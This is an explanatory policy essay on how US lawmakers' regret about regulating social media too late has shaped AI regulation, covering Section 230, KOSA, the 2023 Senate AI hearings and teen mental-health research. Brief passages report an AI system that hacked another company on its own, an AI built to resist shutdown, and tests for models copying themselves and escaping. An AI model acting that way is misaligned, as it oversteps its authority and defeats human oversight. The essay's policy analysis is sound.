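# Regret over social media regulation as a guide for AI policy

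## What do lawmakers regret about social media?

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a US Senate hearing on rules for artificial intelligence by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media." He said it now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he blamed that failure for predators on the internet, toxic content and the exploitation of children.

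Many lawmakers, most of them American and from both parties, have since argued the same way. Governments acted too late on social media, they reason, so governments must act early on AI. This argument, the social media lesson, has shaped proposals on who can sue AI companies, what the states may regulate, how chatbots should treat children and what AI systems may produce. Critics answer that it points lawmakers at the wrong dangers. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

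1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Early rules would have prevented much of that harm.
3. AI resembles social media in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore AI needs early rules.

Each step of this argument can be tested. Whether social media harmed its users can be studied through research on teenagers and the companies' own records. Whether early rules would have helped is harder to settle, because nobody can observe the 2000s under different laws, so the evidence has to come from the rules that legislatures did pass. Whether AI resembles social media depends on which AI harm one has in mind. Someone who accepts all three steps still knows only that rules should come early, not what they should be.

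The resemblance is closest for platform-style harm, meaning harm to users through content or product design, such as compulsive use, encouragement of self-harm, sexual images or disinformation. It is much weaker for frontier capability risk, the risk that one of the most capable general-purpose AI models causes large-scale harm by helping someone prepare a biological attack, carrying out cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Legislators often define these frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The victims may never have used the product. Such harm is already a practical concern. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its AI systems had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).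 The charge against the social media lesson is that it leads Congress to overlearn, meaning to apply the lesson of one memorable case to a new case that differs in important ways.

### Section 230 and the laws of the 1990s

The law at the center of the regret dates from 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It followed two court rulings on whether online services were liable for what their users posted. CompuServe did not review what people wrote in its forums, and a federal court compared it to a newsstand or a library, which is not liable for defamation it doesn't know about. Its competitor Prodigy moderated its message boards with screening software and "Board Leaders" who removed posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of one board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York court held that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher, so it could be sued for libel.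 According to FIRE, a free-speech group, the two rulings together gave cautious companies a good reason to stop moderating.

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted the opposite. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" on the House floor, according to *Liability for Content Hosts*, a paper by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Senator James Exon of Nebraska was meanwhile pushing the Communications Decency Act, which would make it illegal to knowingly send or show indecent material to minors online. Cox and Wyden wrote their measure partly because they worried about how Exon's approach would affect free speech, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Congress passed both measures in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down two of the decency provisions the next year, but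 Cox and Wyden's measure, Section 230, survived.

The central sentence of Section 230 states that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. Another clause protects services that in good faith take down material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Congress wanted companies to be able to moderate content, which means deciding what may appear, what comes down and what fewer people see, without fear of lawsuits. Companies can still be held liable for content they helped to create or develop, and the immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

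Courts interpreted the protection broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court, ruling for America Online, read it to bar any suit over a publisher's traditional editorial choices, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post. Later courts applied it to social media companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes appeals judge Robert Katzmann, who complained in 2019 that the immunity now reached activities "undreamt of in 1996." When members of Congress decided who would be liable for online content, they could not have known what a ranked feed was.

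Congress's other lasting law on children from that period, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It does not limit what a service shows children or the techniques it uses to hold their attention, and it does not cover teenagers.

### Hearings without statutes, 2018 to 2022

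For years afterward, platforms (online services that host and rank their users' material) grew under those two laws with little new federal regulation. The mood in Washington changed in 2018. That April, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The hearings are mostly remembered for Zuckerberg's reply, "Senator, we run ads," to Senator Orrin Hatch, who did not seem to know how a free service made money.

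The second shock came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. In one, company researchers wrote that 32 percent of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The finding was based on the girls' own reports, and how much it proves about cause is a question for research on teenagers, but it was enough to prompt political action. Facebook disputed Haugen's account and pointed to its spending on monitoring harmful content, but senators of both parties had bills ready within days. Hawley's bill would have made social media companies liable for bodily or mental harm to children.

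Blumenthal was also mocked at that autumn's hearings for asking a Facebook executive to "commit to ending finsta," slang for a teenager's secret second Instagram account. Some critics took this as proof that Congress was too ignorant to regulate the industry. Michigan Public's *What Sen. Blumenthal's 'finsta' flub says about Congress' grasp of Big Tech* also quotes Jesse Lehrich of the advocacy group Accountable Tech, who thought the senators were "worlds ahead" of where they had been in 2018. Lehrich seems closer to the truth. By 2021 the senators understood the business well enough to describe it, but they still did not pass a law.

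Lawmakers' clearest regret is about privacy. The United States had no general federal privacy law in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill to create one, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the House floor, in part because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger protections.

Congress did change the law in 2018, when it added an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. The exception let victims bring certain civil suits, and state prosecutors bring certain charges, that the immunity might have blocked. The same act created new liability for anyone who runs an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Celebrate Senate Passage of the Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), a statement from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office,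 overlooked this law when it described the children's safety bill the Senate had just approved as the first major reform to the tech industry since 1998. Whether or not the 2018 exception did more good than harm, it showed that Congress could narrow Section 230.

The states did more than Congress. California passed a general consumer privacy law in 2018, and Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had followed by the end of 2022. That year California also passed a law on the design of online services for children. There are now 24 state consumer privacy laws, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026), although many newer state laws on minors face challenges in court. The usual regret is therefore too broad, and an accurate version would be limited to Congress, which by the end of 2022 had passed no general privacy law and no law on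 how platforms treat teenagers.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act, the bill meant to fill the second of those gaps, has been before Congress for nearly five years. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Blumenthal introduced it on February 16, 2022, after five subcommittee hearings. The original text, as summarized by Blackburn's office in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022), would have required platforms to use the strongest settings for minors by default, let minors turn off addictive features and algorithmic recommendations, undergo a yearly independent audit and open data to outside researchers. It would also have made platforms responsible for preventing and mitigating harms such as the promotion of suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Most of the fighting over the bill since then has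 been about this last obligation, which lawyers call a duty of care.

The first version died at the end of that Congress. The sponsors tried again in May 2023, the month of Blumenthal's AI hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024. The three opponents were Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Wyden, by then a senator (Millar and Marshall, 2024). Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, was voting against the best-known attempt to correct its legacy, and like the other two he was worried about censorship.

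The kids online safety bill stalled in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson announced in December 2024 that Republicans would wait for the incoming Trump administration, and he spoke of the need to protect free speech, as Axios reported in *Johnson shuts down effort to pass kids online safety bill this year* (2024). Other House leaders thought the bill was heavy-handed and feared it could make some conservative content harder for children to reach.

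Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a third time in May 2025, and this time the two chambers advanced different versions. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package that includes its own version of the act and parental controls that extend to AI chatbots. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved Blackburn and Blumenthal's version by voice vote.

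According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the House bill would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a short list of harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale of products such as drugs and alcohol, and financial deception. The Senate bill would require reasonable care in the design of every feature, and its longer list of harms also includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and the depression and anxiety that go with compulsive use. These additions are close to the harms described in Haugen's documents. The House bill would require safeguards that limit features that encourage compulsive use, but it would not hold platforms responsible for the outcome.

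Both bills leave room for state laws. Federal law can displace state law, an effect known as preemption, but under floor preemption stricter state laws survive. Representative Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, defended this approach to colleagues as "a floor, not the ceiling." Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that supporters of the Senate bill called the House standard too weak, while free-speech groups objected that the government should not redesign the places where people talk.

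Neither bill is law. On September 30, Paul blocked Blumenthal's request to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent. On November 3, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass it. They had just reached a multibillion-dollar settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, and they argued that a deal with one company could not protect children across the industry, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The full Senate had not voted by the end of November. Some in the Senate saw a chance to add the bill to the annual defense bill, as Connecticut Public reported in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). If that fails, the sponsors must start over in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers but without Blackburn, who is leaving to become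 governor of Tennessee.

### Why Congress failed, and what that implies for AI

Lawmakers who regret past social media policy disagree about what went wrong. Some blame legal immunity, while others blame delay, partisan deadlock or industry lobbying. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

The most common regret is giving platforms legal immunity. In May 2023 Blumenthal cited Section 230 as his example of a past mistake. Hawley, the senior Republican on his panel, told Roll Call that he wanted it to be "abundantly clear that the corporations that develop AI can be sued" (*Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*). In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2024) argues that Section 230 is the foundation of the advertising business because it lets platforms decide who sees what based on profit, without being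 liable for the consequences. She would repeal it. The equivalent policy for AI is to deny developers any such immunity and let courts make them pay for the harm they cause.

Section 230 explains only some of the failure. It kept many injured people from suing, but it did not stop Congress from passing a privacy law or requiring safer default settings. Repealing it would not allow every lawsuit, because the First Amendment would still protect some decisions to host or remove speech. Plaintiffs also won verdicts against social media companies in Los Angeles and New Mexico in 2026 with Section 230 still in force. Senators then cited those verdicts to argue for the children's bill at a hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*.

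By July 2023 Blumenthal was emphasizing a different mistake. He told another hearing that the mistake on social media "was to delay and disregard the danger," according to the version his office published. If delay was the mistake, lawsuits are a poor remedy because courts act only after an injury. The remedy has to work in advance, for example through tests before release or the license for the most capable models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed to the same subcommittee in May.

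Congress did act early on the internet, with Section 230 and with Exon's rules to protect children, though the Supreme Court struck down the core of those rules. Congress passed Section 230 before anyone understood the industry it would govern, so regret over that law is closer to an argument for waiting. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, drew roughly that conclusion in 2023, when he warned colleagues not to "rush headlong into solutions" for AI before they understood it. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, attributed the slowness to the Senate's founders, who he said designed it to slow things down. If he is right, urging Congress to act faster will not do much. An agency that can write and revise rules without a new law each time might do more, and several senators liked that idea in 2023. Three years later, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia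 told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and Congress had still not created such an agency.

Michael Frank, then of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, emphasized partisan conflict over speech. He writes in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* that in 2015 roughly three in four Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect. The parties began to divide after the 2016 election, and divided further after Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump in 2021. Both now want to change Section 230, but Democratic proposals would tend to make platforms take down more content, while Republicans want them to take down less. Frank advises AI policymakers to avoid content rules, which would destroy whatever agreement the parties still have. That advice is uncomfortable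 for people who came to AI policy because they were angry about disinformation and toxic posts.

Deadlock between the parties explains the Section 230 fight well but the other failures poorly. A privacy bill cleared its committee 53 to 2, and a children's bill won the votes of 91 senators. Both bills had support from both parties, but such bills stalled between the two chambers, over particular clauses, and with House leaders.

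Tech companies lobbied those offices. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* describes how Amazon, Google and Meta used their connections to influential members in 2024, including Republican majority leader Steve Scalise, and cast the bill as an attack on free speech. The companies also targeted Pallone. Parents whose children had died or been seriously injured opposed them. People who blame the failure on lobbying should want AI rules that do not depend on company goodwill. Frank reaches a similar conclusion from a federal program for sharing information on cyber threats, which many businesses joined but to which few contributed anything useful. He argues that the good faith of leading AI firms is no reason to forgo binding requirements.

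Lobbying was not the only obstacle, since civil liberties groups and Wyden opposed the duty of care for their own reasons. The AI industry also looks different on the surface, because by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asking for more government oversight and President Trump was resisting it. But Facebook's history is a reason to be careful with such requests. Zuckerberg called for more regulation in his 2018 appearance, as MediaWell noted when Altman did the same in 2023, and in 2021 his company bought advertisements in favor of updating the 1996 telecommunications law. By 2024, the company was lobbying to stop a bill that was one House vote away from passage.

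## How have lawmakers applied the social media lesson to AI since 2023?

The comparison predates Blumenthal's hearing. In March 2023 Aleksander Mądry, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House committee he hoped the country would not use "the same playbook we used for social media," according to Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*. He warned against self-regulation because technology companies have different priorities from the government. Since then lawmakers with very different harms in mind have used the same regret to argue for a licensing agency, lawsuits, protecting children and leaving the states free to act.

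### May 2023: one regret, several remedies

At least six of the 13 senators who came to Blumenthal's hearing warned against repeating the mistakes of social media, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Blumenthal opened with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, which software had made from his floor speeches. He said the country had already seen AI harms including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and he called the loss of millions of jobs his "biggest nightmare". He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, let in independent researchers and pay for the harm they caused. He was willing to consider bans on the most extreme uses, such as commercial invasions of privacy.

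Durbin said the government's mistake was giving online platforms "some breathing space," which led to child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. He was struck that AI companies now seemed to be asking for liability standards and targeted rules from the start.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued from the case of a mother who told a social media company three times that its app was being used to bully her child, got no answer, and could not sue after the child killed herself. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this should not happen again, and all three accepted that AI companies should face liability. Graham also wanted an agency that could license AI tools and revoke those licenses, noting that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

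Senator Josh Hawley preferred the courts because, he said, agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. He wanted Congress to create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue. Gary Marcus, a witness and emeritus professor at New York University, objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. When Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Hawley's office, named election integrity and company liability in its headline as his main concerns that day.

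Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late on generative AI as it had been on social media, because the consequences would be orders of magnitude greater. He worried about false information, impersonation, chatbots that encourage self-destructive behavior, and elections. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said social media companies had spent too little on moderating content in languages other than English, and he feared that AI companies would neglect the same people. He asked OpenAI and IBM what they were doing about it but did not propose a law.

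Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate. Congress had set up no similar oversight for social media, and he called the result "very destructive." Peter Welch of Vermont wanted a single commission to cover social media and AI because he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology by itself.

Most of these remedies came from other industries. Graham took his from nuclear power and Booker from cars, while Marcus wanted safety reviews like those of the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison with social media gave senators a reason to hurry, but those who think the United States failed to regulate social media cannot use American social media rules as a model. Liability was the exception, since regret over Section 230 is a direct argument for denying AI companies the same immunity. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced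 a bill to do that within weeks of the hearing.

People could also agree on a remedy while worrying about different harms. Graham and Altman both wanted licenses, but Graham was thinking of people who are injured by a product and have no recourse. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what AI models could do at the time. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where to draw the line, Altman suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on capabilities such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. He wanted to spare startups and open-source developers. A license written to protect the child in Graham's example would have to cover small consumer apps, many of which Altman's would exempt.

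Altman also made the most direct objection to the comparison. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about lines at a polling place and getting one that sent voters to an invented address. Altman replied that "this is not social media" and needed a different response. He said a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change the text before sharing it, although it may then spread through social media. That is a fair point about election rumors, where much of the damage comes from sharing, but it applies less to harm that someone suffers in a private conversation with the chatbot.

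Ossoff said that companies that earn more when people spend longer on a screen design their products to increase that time, including for children. He advised Altman to get "way ahead of this issue." Altman answered that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and did not try to maximize engagement. But when Booker asked whether it would ever sell ads, Altman said he "wouldn't say never." OpenAI's difference from social media companies therefore depended partly on a business model it was free to change.

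Frontier dangers came up in May, but separately from social media. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and that Congress might damage the technology by regulating it in ignorance. The second assumption is nearly the opposite of the social media lesson. Altman's reply included tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape.

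Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Marcus pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Altman thought it appropriate that it had mostly dealt with current risks, but he asked the senators to make time for later ones.

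### July 2023: the same regret beside frontier dangers

By the next hearing, on July 25, Sen. Richard Blumenthal's emphasis had shifted. In May he had been wary of a new agency, warning that companies would "run circles" around one that lacked money and scientists. By July he had concluded that the country needed one, and he wanted it to research countermeasures as well as write rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he spoke of pandemic-grade viruses, an AI system built to resist shutdown, and a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. Shortly afterward, having just named extinction and lost jobs as dangers, he warned against repeating the mistakes of social media. His office's account of the threats also began with biological dangers and nuclear weapons.

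The witnesses probably explain much of the change. Blumenthal said their written testimony had reinforced the public's nightmares, and it was a different panel from the one in May:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity experts. AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two to three years. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release.
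- Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, warned about losing control of superhuman systems. He asked for licenses and for research on defenses against AI that escapes control.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves, and mandatory recalls for systems that break the rules.

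Hawley, Klobuchar and Sen. Marsha Blackburn also brought up social media that afternoon, but none of them used it to argue about these dangers. Hawley used it to argue about corporate power. He said AI and social media had "all the same players," naming Google, Microsoft and Meta, and that Congress had talked about those companies for years without passing anything meaningful. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and asked whether Anthropic's chatbot might end up inside Google's search engine. The remedy he proposed was still the right to sue.

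Klobuchar blamed Congress for passing Section 230 and then failing to follow it up. She listed harms such as fentanyl sold to children online, lost privacy, and small businesses pushed down in search results. She most wanted to stop AI-made election ads showing people who weren't real, although she acknowledged that this was not the day's main subject.

Blackburn told Amodei that nobody had intended social media to harm children or put them in touch with drug dealers, and that Congress was now trying to clean up. The same concern about unintended harms applies at least as well to a model that could help someone make a weapon, but Blackburn went on to privacy and musicians' livelihoods. She told the story of a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

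Russell came closest to connecting the two subjects. He studies what happens when people give an AI system a goal that is slightly wrong and the system pursues it anyway. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarizing societies. On this account, the platforms are an early and fairly weak case of the control problem that worried Bengio. Russell was using social media to explain how the technology fails, while the senators mostly cited it as a failure by Congress.

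People who wanted Congress to discuss catastrophe were pleased with the July hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended both the witnesses and the senators for discussing existential risks. An online post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, noted that the hearing had focused on such risks "a surprising amount." Both reactions are fair, but the discussion owed more to the choice of witnesses than to the comparison with social media. Senators had made that comparison repeatedly in May without discussing biological weapons.

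### How much weight did the lesson carry?

The two hearings were part of a series of six. The third, in September 2023, was about legislation, and its witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The later hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach (2026) studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and did not find the social media lesson among the dominant themes.

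Leach grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, into broad themes. She was looking for shared ideas about AI that help the industry, especially ones that company witnesses introduce and senators then repeat. She gives the number of witnesses inconsistently. She reports 21 in describing her method and lists 21 in her appendix, but later writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen. The correct total is 21. If ten is the correct number for industry, its share falls from well over half to just under half, which weakens her claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The industry count also depends on how witnesses are classified, since her appendix lists Marcus and Bengio as both academics and industry figures.

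Her first theme is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of AI someday helping to cure cancer but admitted that current systems could not, and Leach argues that senators repeated such hopes without the qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable. Dally said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," and Booker had used the same image in May. The third is national rivalry, the belief that American companies must stay ahead and that American rules should suit American values. Coons worried that China was building the Communist Party's values into its AI, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies.

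The absence of social media from this list is only weak evidence that senators rarely mentioned it. Leach looked for ideas that serve the industry, and regret over social media mostly works against the industry, so she was likely to leave it out even if senators mentioned it constantly. She also doesn't report how often each theme appears. The transcripts show that comparisons between AI and social media were common in the first two hearings, and Courthouse News opened its report on the May hearing with the comparison.

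Her study is more useful for showing the limits of the lesson. The same senators who said Congress had acted too late on social media mostly assumed that nobody could slow AI down. Blumenthal said in May that "the world won't wait" and in July that he did not think a pause in development would happen. Booker said that nobody was pausing. The argument for acting early led mainly to proposals about the conditions under which companies would build and sell AI systems, rather than to questions about whether they should build some systems at all.

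Leach goes too far when she writes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider limiting the companies' power. Blumenthal proposed licensing for high-risk AI development at the hearing she quotes, and Altman had agreed in May that an agency should be able to revoke a license and put a company out of business. A license that the government can revoke limits a company's power, although the agency might not have been tough enough.

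Some lawmakers have also linked the social media lesson to national rivalry. Blumenthal complained in May that Europe was ahead of the United States on social media and said America needed to lead on AI. In July, Klobuchar likewise wanted an American approach so that the country would not simply defer to the rest of the world. Part of their regret was that other governments had regulated social media first. This gave them a reason for early regulation that senators worried about competition could accept, but it also made them cautious about any rule that might slow American companies.

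The lesson seems to have mattered most as a reason to act quickly and as an argument against immunity. It had much less influence on which harms senators discussed. Those varied with the witnesses and what each senator already cared about.

### From addictive AI to state authority, 2024 to 2026

AI safety groups used the lesson too. The Center for AI Policy, which had praised the July hearing for its attention to existential risk, turned to social media the following spring in *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024). It asked readers to think about "extraordinarily addictive content feeds" rather than biological weapons and cyberattacks. It compared the danger to *WALL-E*, a film in which people on a spaceship do little but watch screens while machines look after them, and warned that AI might replace almost all human brainpower in the workforce within the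 decade.

The group wanted Congress to pass enforceable legislation that session, but its essay did not say what the law should require. This is only one essay, and the group may have been sincerely worried about addiction or may have chosen a harm that members of Congress already understood. Either way, an organization concerned with existential risk set biological weapons aside when it compared AI with social media. Because it had every reason to discuss other harms, its choice somewhat supports the charge that the comparison favors platform-style harm.

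By 2026 the lesson had become closely tied to children. At a January hearing on screen time, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said Congress had failed to act over the past decade as social media's harm to children grew, and "cannot make the same mistake now." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* reports that she was especially concerned about companion chatbots, AI systems built or used for ongoing, human-like personal conversation. Witnesses at the hearing thought these chatbots could be worse for children than social media. The same day, Cantwell and Klobuchar wrote to the Consumer Product Safety Commission about AI in toys.

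Cantwell wanted federal standards, but she also concluded that if Congress is likely to be late again, it should not stop the states from acting in the meantime. That idea had played little part in the 2023 hearings. She had helped lead the fight against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. At the January hearing she asked Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, what Michigan was doing. Legislators there had just introduced a bill to restrict companion chatbots that might encourage self-harm or engage young people in sexual conversations, and to limit designs that optimize for engagement. The limit on those designs addresses the same commercial incentive that Ossoff had raised with Altman.

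Blackburn's record shows that regret over social media can support either preempting state laws or protecting them. In May 2023 she complained that Congress had never set a preemptive national standard for online privacy. Two years later she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strip the moratorium on state AI laws. These positions are compatible, because a senator can want one national rule and still refuse to cancel state rules when there is no national rule to replace them. But citing the failure on social media as a reason for federal action doesn't settle what should happen to state laws.

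Cantwell argued for protecting children and consumers, but blocking a general moratorium protects state laws on every kind of AI harm. A lawmaker who opposes a moratorium can therefore help preserve any state rules on the risks of frontier models' capabilities without mentioning those risks.

The table lists the main uses of the lesson. Some speakers named harms social media had already caused, and others named harms they expected from AI.

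| Speaker and date | Harm named | Remedy proposed or favored |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | Disinformation, discrimination, impersonation, job losses | Testing, disclosure, access for researchers, liability, some bans |
| Durbin, May 2023 | Child exploitation, cyberbullying and drug sales on platforms | Liability standards and targeted rules from the start |
| Graham, May 2023 | Injury without recourse, as when bullying leads to a child's death | Lawsuits and a licensing agency |
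| Coons, May 2023 | False information, impersonation, self-destructive behavior, election manipulation | Early national and international regulation |
| Padilla, May 2023 | Neglect of people who do not use English | More attention to other languages; no law proposed |
| Booker, May 2023 | Harm from unregulated technology, concentrated corporate power | Safety rules and a specialized agency |
| Blumenthal, July 2023 | Engineered pandemics, loss of control, nuclear error, job losses | Agency, licensing, outside testing, research on countermeasures |
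| Hawley, July 2023 | Corporate power over workers, children and consumers | A right to sue AI companies |
| Klobuchar, July 2023 | Fake election material, harm to children online | Federal safeguards, including rules on election ads |
| Blackburn, July 2023 | Unintended harm to children, lost privacy, use of artists' work | Mandatory safeguards and a federal privacy standard |
| Center for AI Policy, March 2024 | Addictive AI and loss of personal autonomy | Enforceable federal legislation |
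| Cantwell, January 2026 | Harm to children, especially from companion chatbots | Federal standards, with states free to act |

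## Did social media do the harm, and would earlier rules have prevented it?

The senators who cited social media in 2023 treated its harm to children as a fact. Researchers are more divided, partly because they are answering two different questions. Some ask whether social media hurts a meaningful number of the teenagers who use it. Others ask whether it caused the decline in teenage mental health that began in the United States and several other Western countries in the early 2010s. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes the two sides as "talking past each other." The social media lesson depends only on serious harm to users, so it could be right even if something else caused most of the decline.

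### The evidence on teenagers

Some of the harm can be established with little statistical work. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) describe an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, which became public through the whistleblower Arturo Béjar. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28 percent had witnessed bullying. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents a year encounter dangers such as cyberbullying, sexual predators or drug dealers on the major platforms. Durbin and Graham were talking about such harms in 2023.

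The main dispute is over whether social media causes depression and anxiety. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and the psychologist Jean Twenge attribute much of the rise in teenage distress since about 2012 to smartphones and social media. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are prominent skeptics. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski reported that the link between social media use and poor mental health was small. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, summarizes the skeptics' argument that if social media were the main cause of a steep national decline in mental health, studies of individuals should find much larger effects. Odgers also suspects that poor mental health often leads teenagers to use platforms more, or to use them differently.

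Large surveys can support either side, depending on the analysis. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used it that much. But Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

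Haidt and Rausch reply that this average combined depression and anxiety with other things, such as social well-being. In the same research, the correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety alone. Twenge and Haidt make a similar complaint about averages that combine girls with boys. They have a point, but a correlation of 0.13 still means that social media use accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression. That can be true while the heaviest users face double the risk, because most teenagers are not among them and depression has many other causes.

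None of this shows what causes what. Following the same teenagers for years helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. After adjustment for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and other differences, using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers a year later. For girls aged 12 and 13 the figure was 10.8, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 18.9. There was no clear pattern for self-harm.

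A much larger study in Greater Manchester reached a different result. *New large study finds little evidence*, the researchers' own article in PsyPost, reports that they followed more than 25,000 pupils over three school years, starting at age 12 or 13, and found little evidence that time spent on social media causes mental health problems. Haidt and Rausch maintain that most good long-term studies favor their side, and that the three studies Odgers cited for reverse causation do not support her. They also acknowledge that some research finds influence in both directions. The Manchester study is too large to dismiss, but it shares a weakness with the Melbourne study, since both relied on teenagers' own estimates of how long they spent online.

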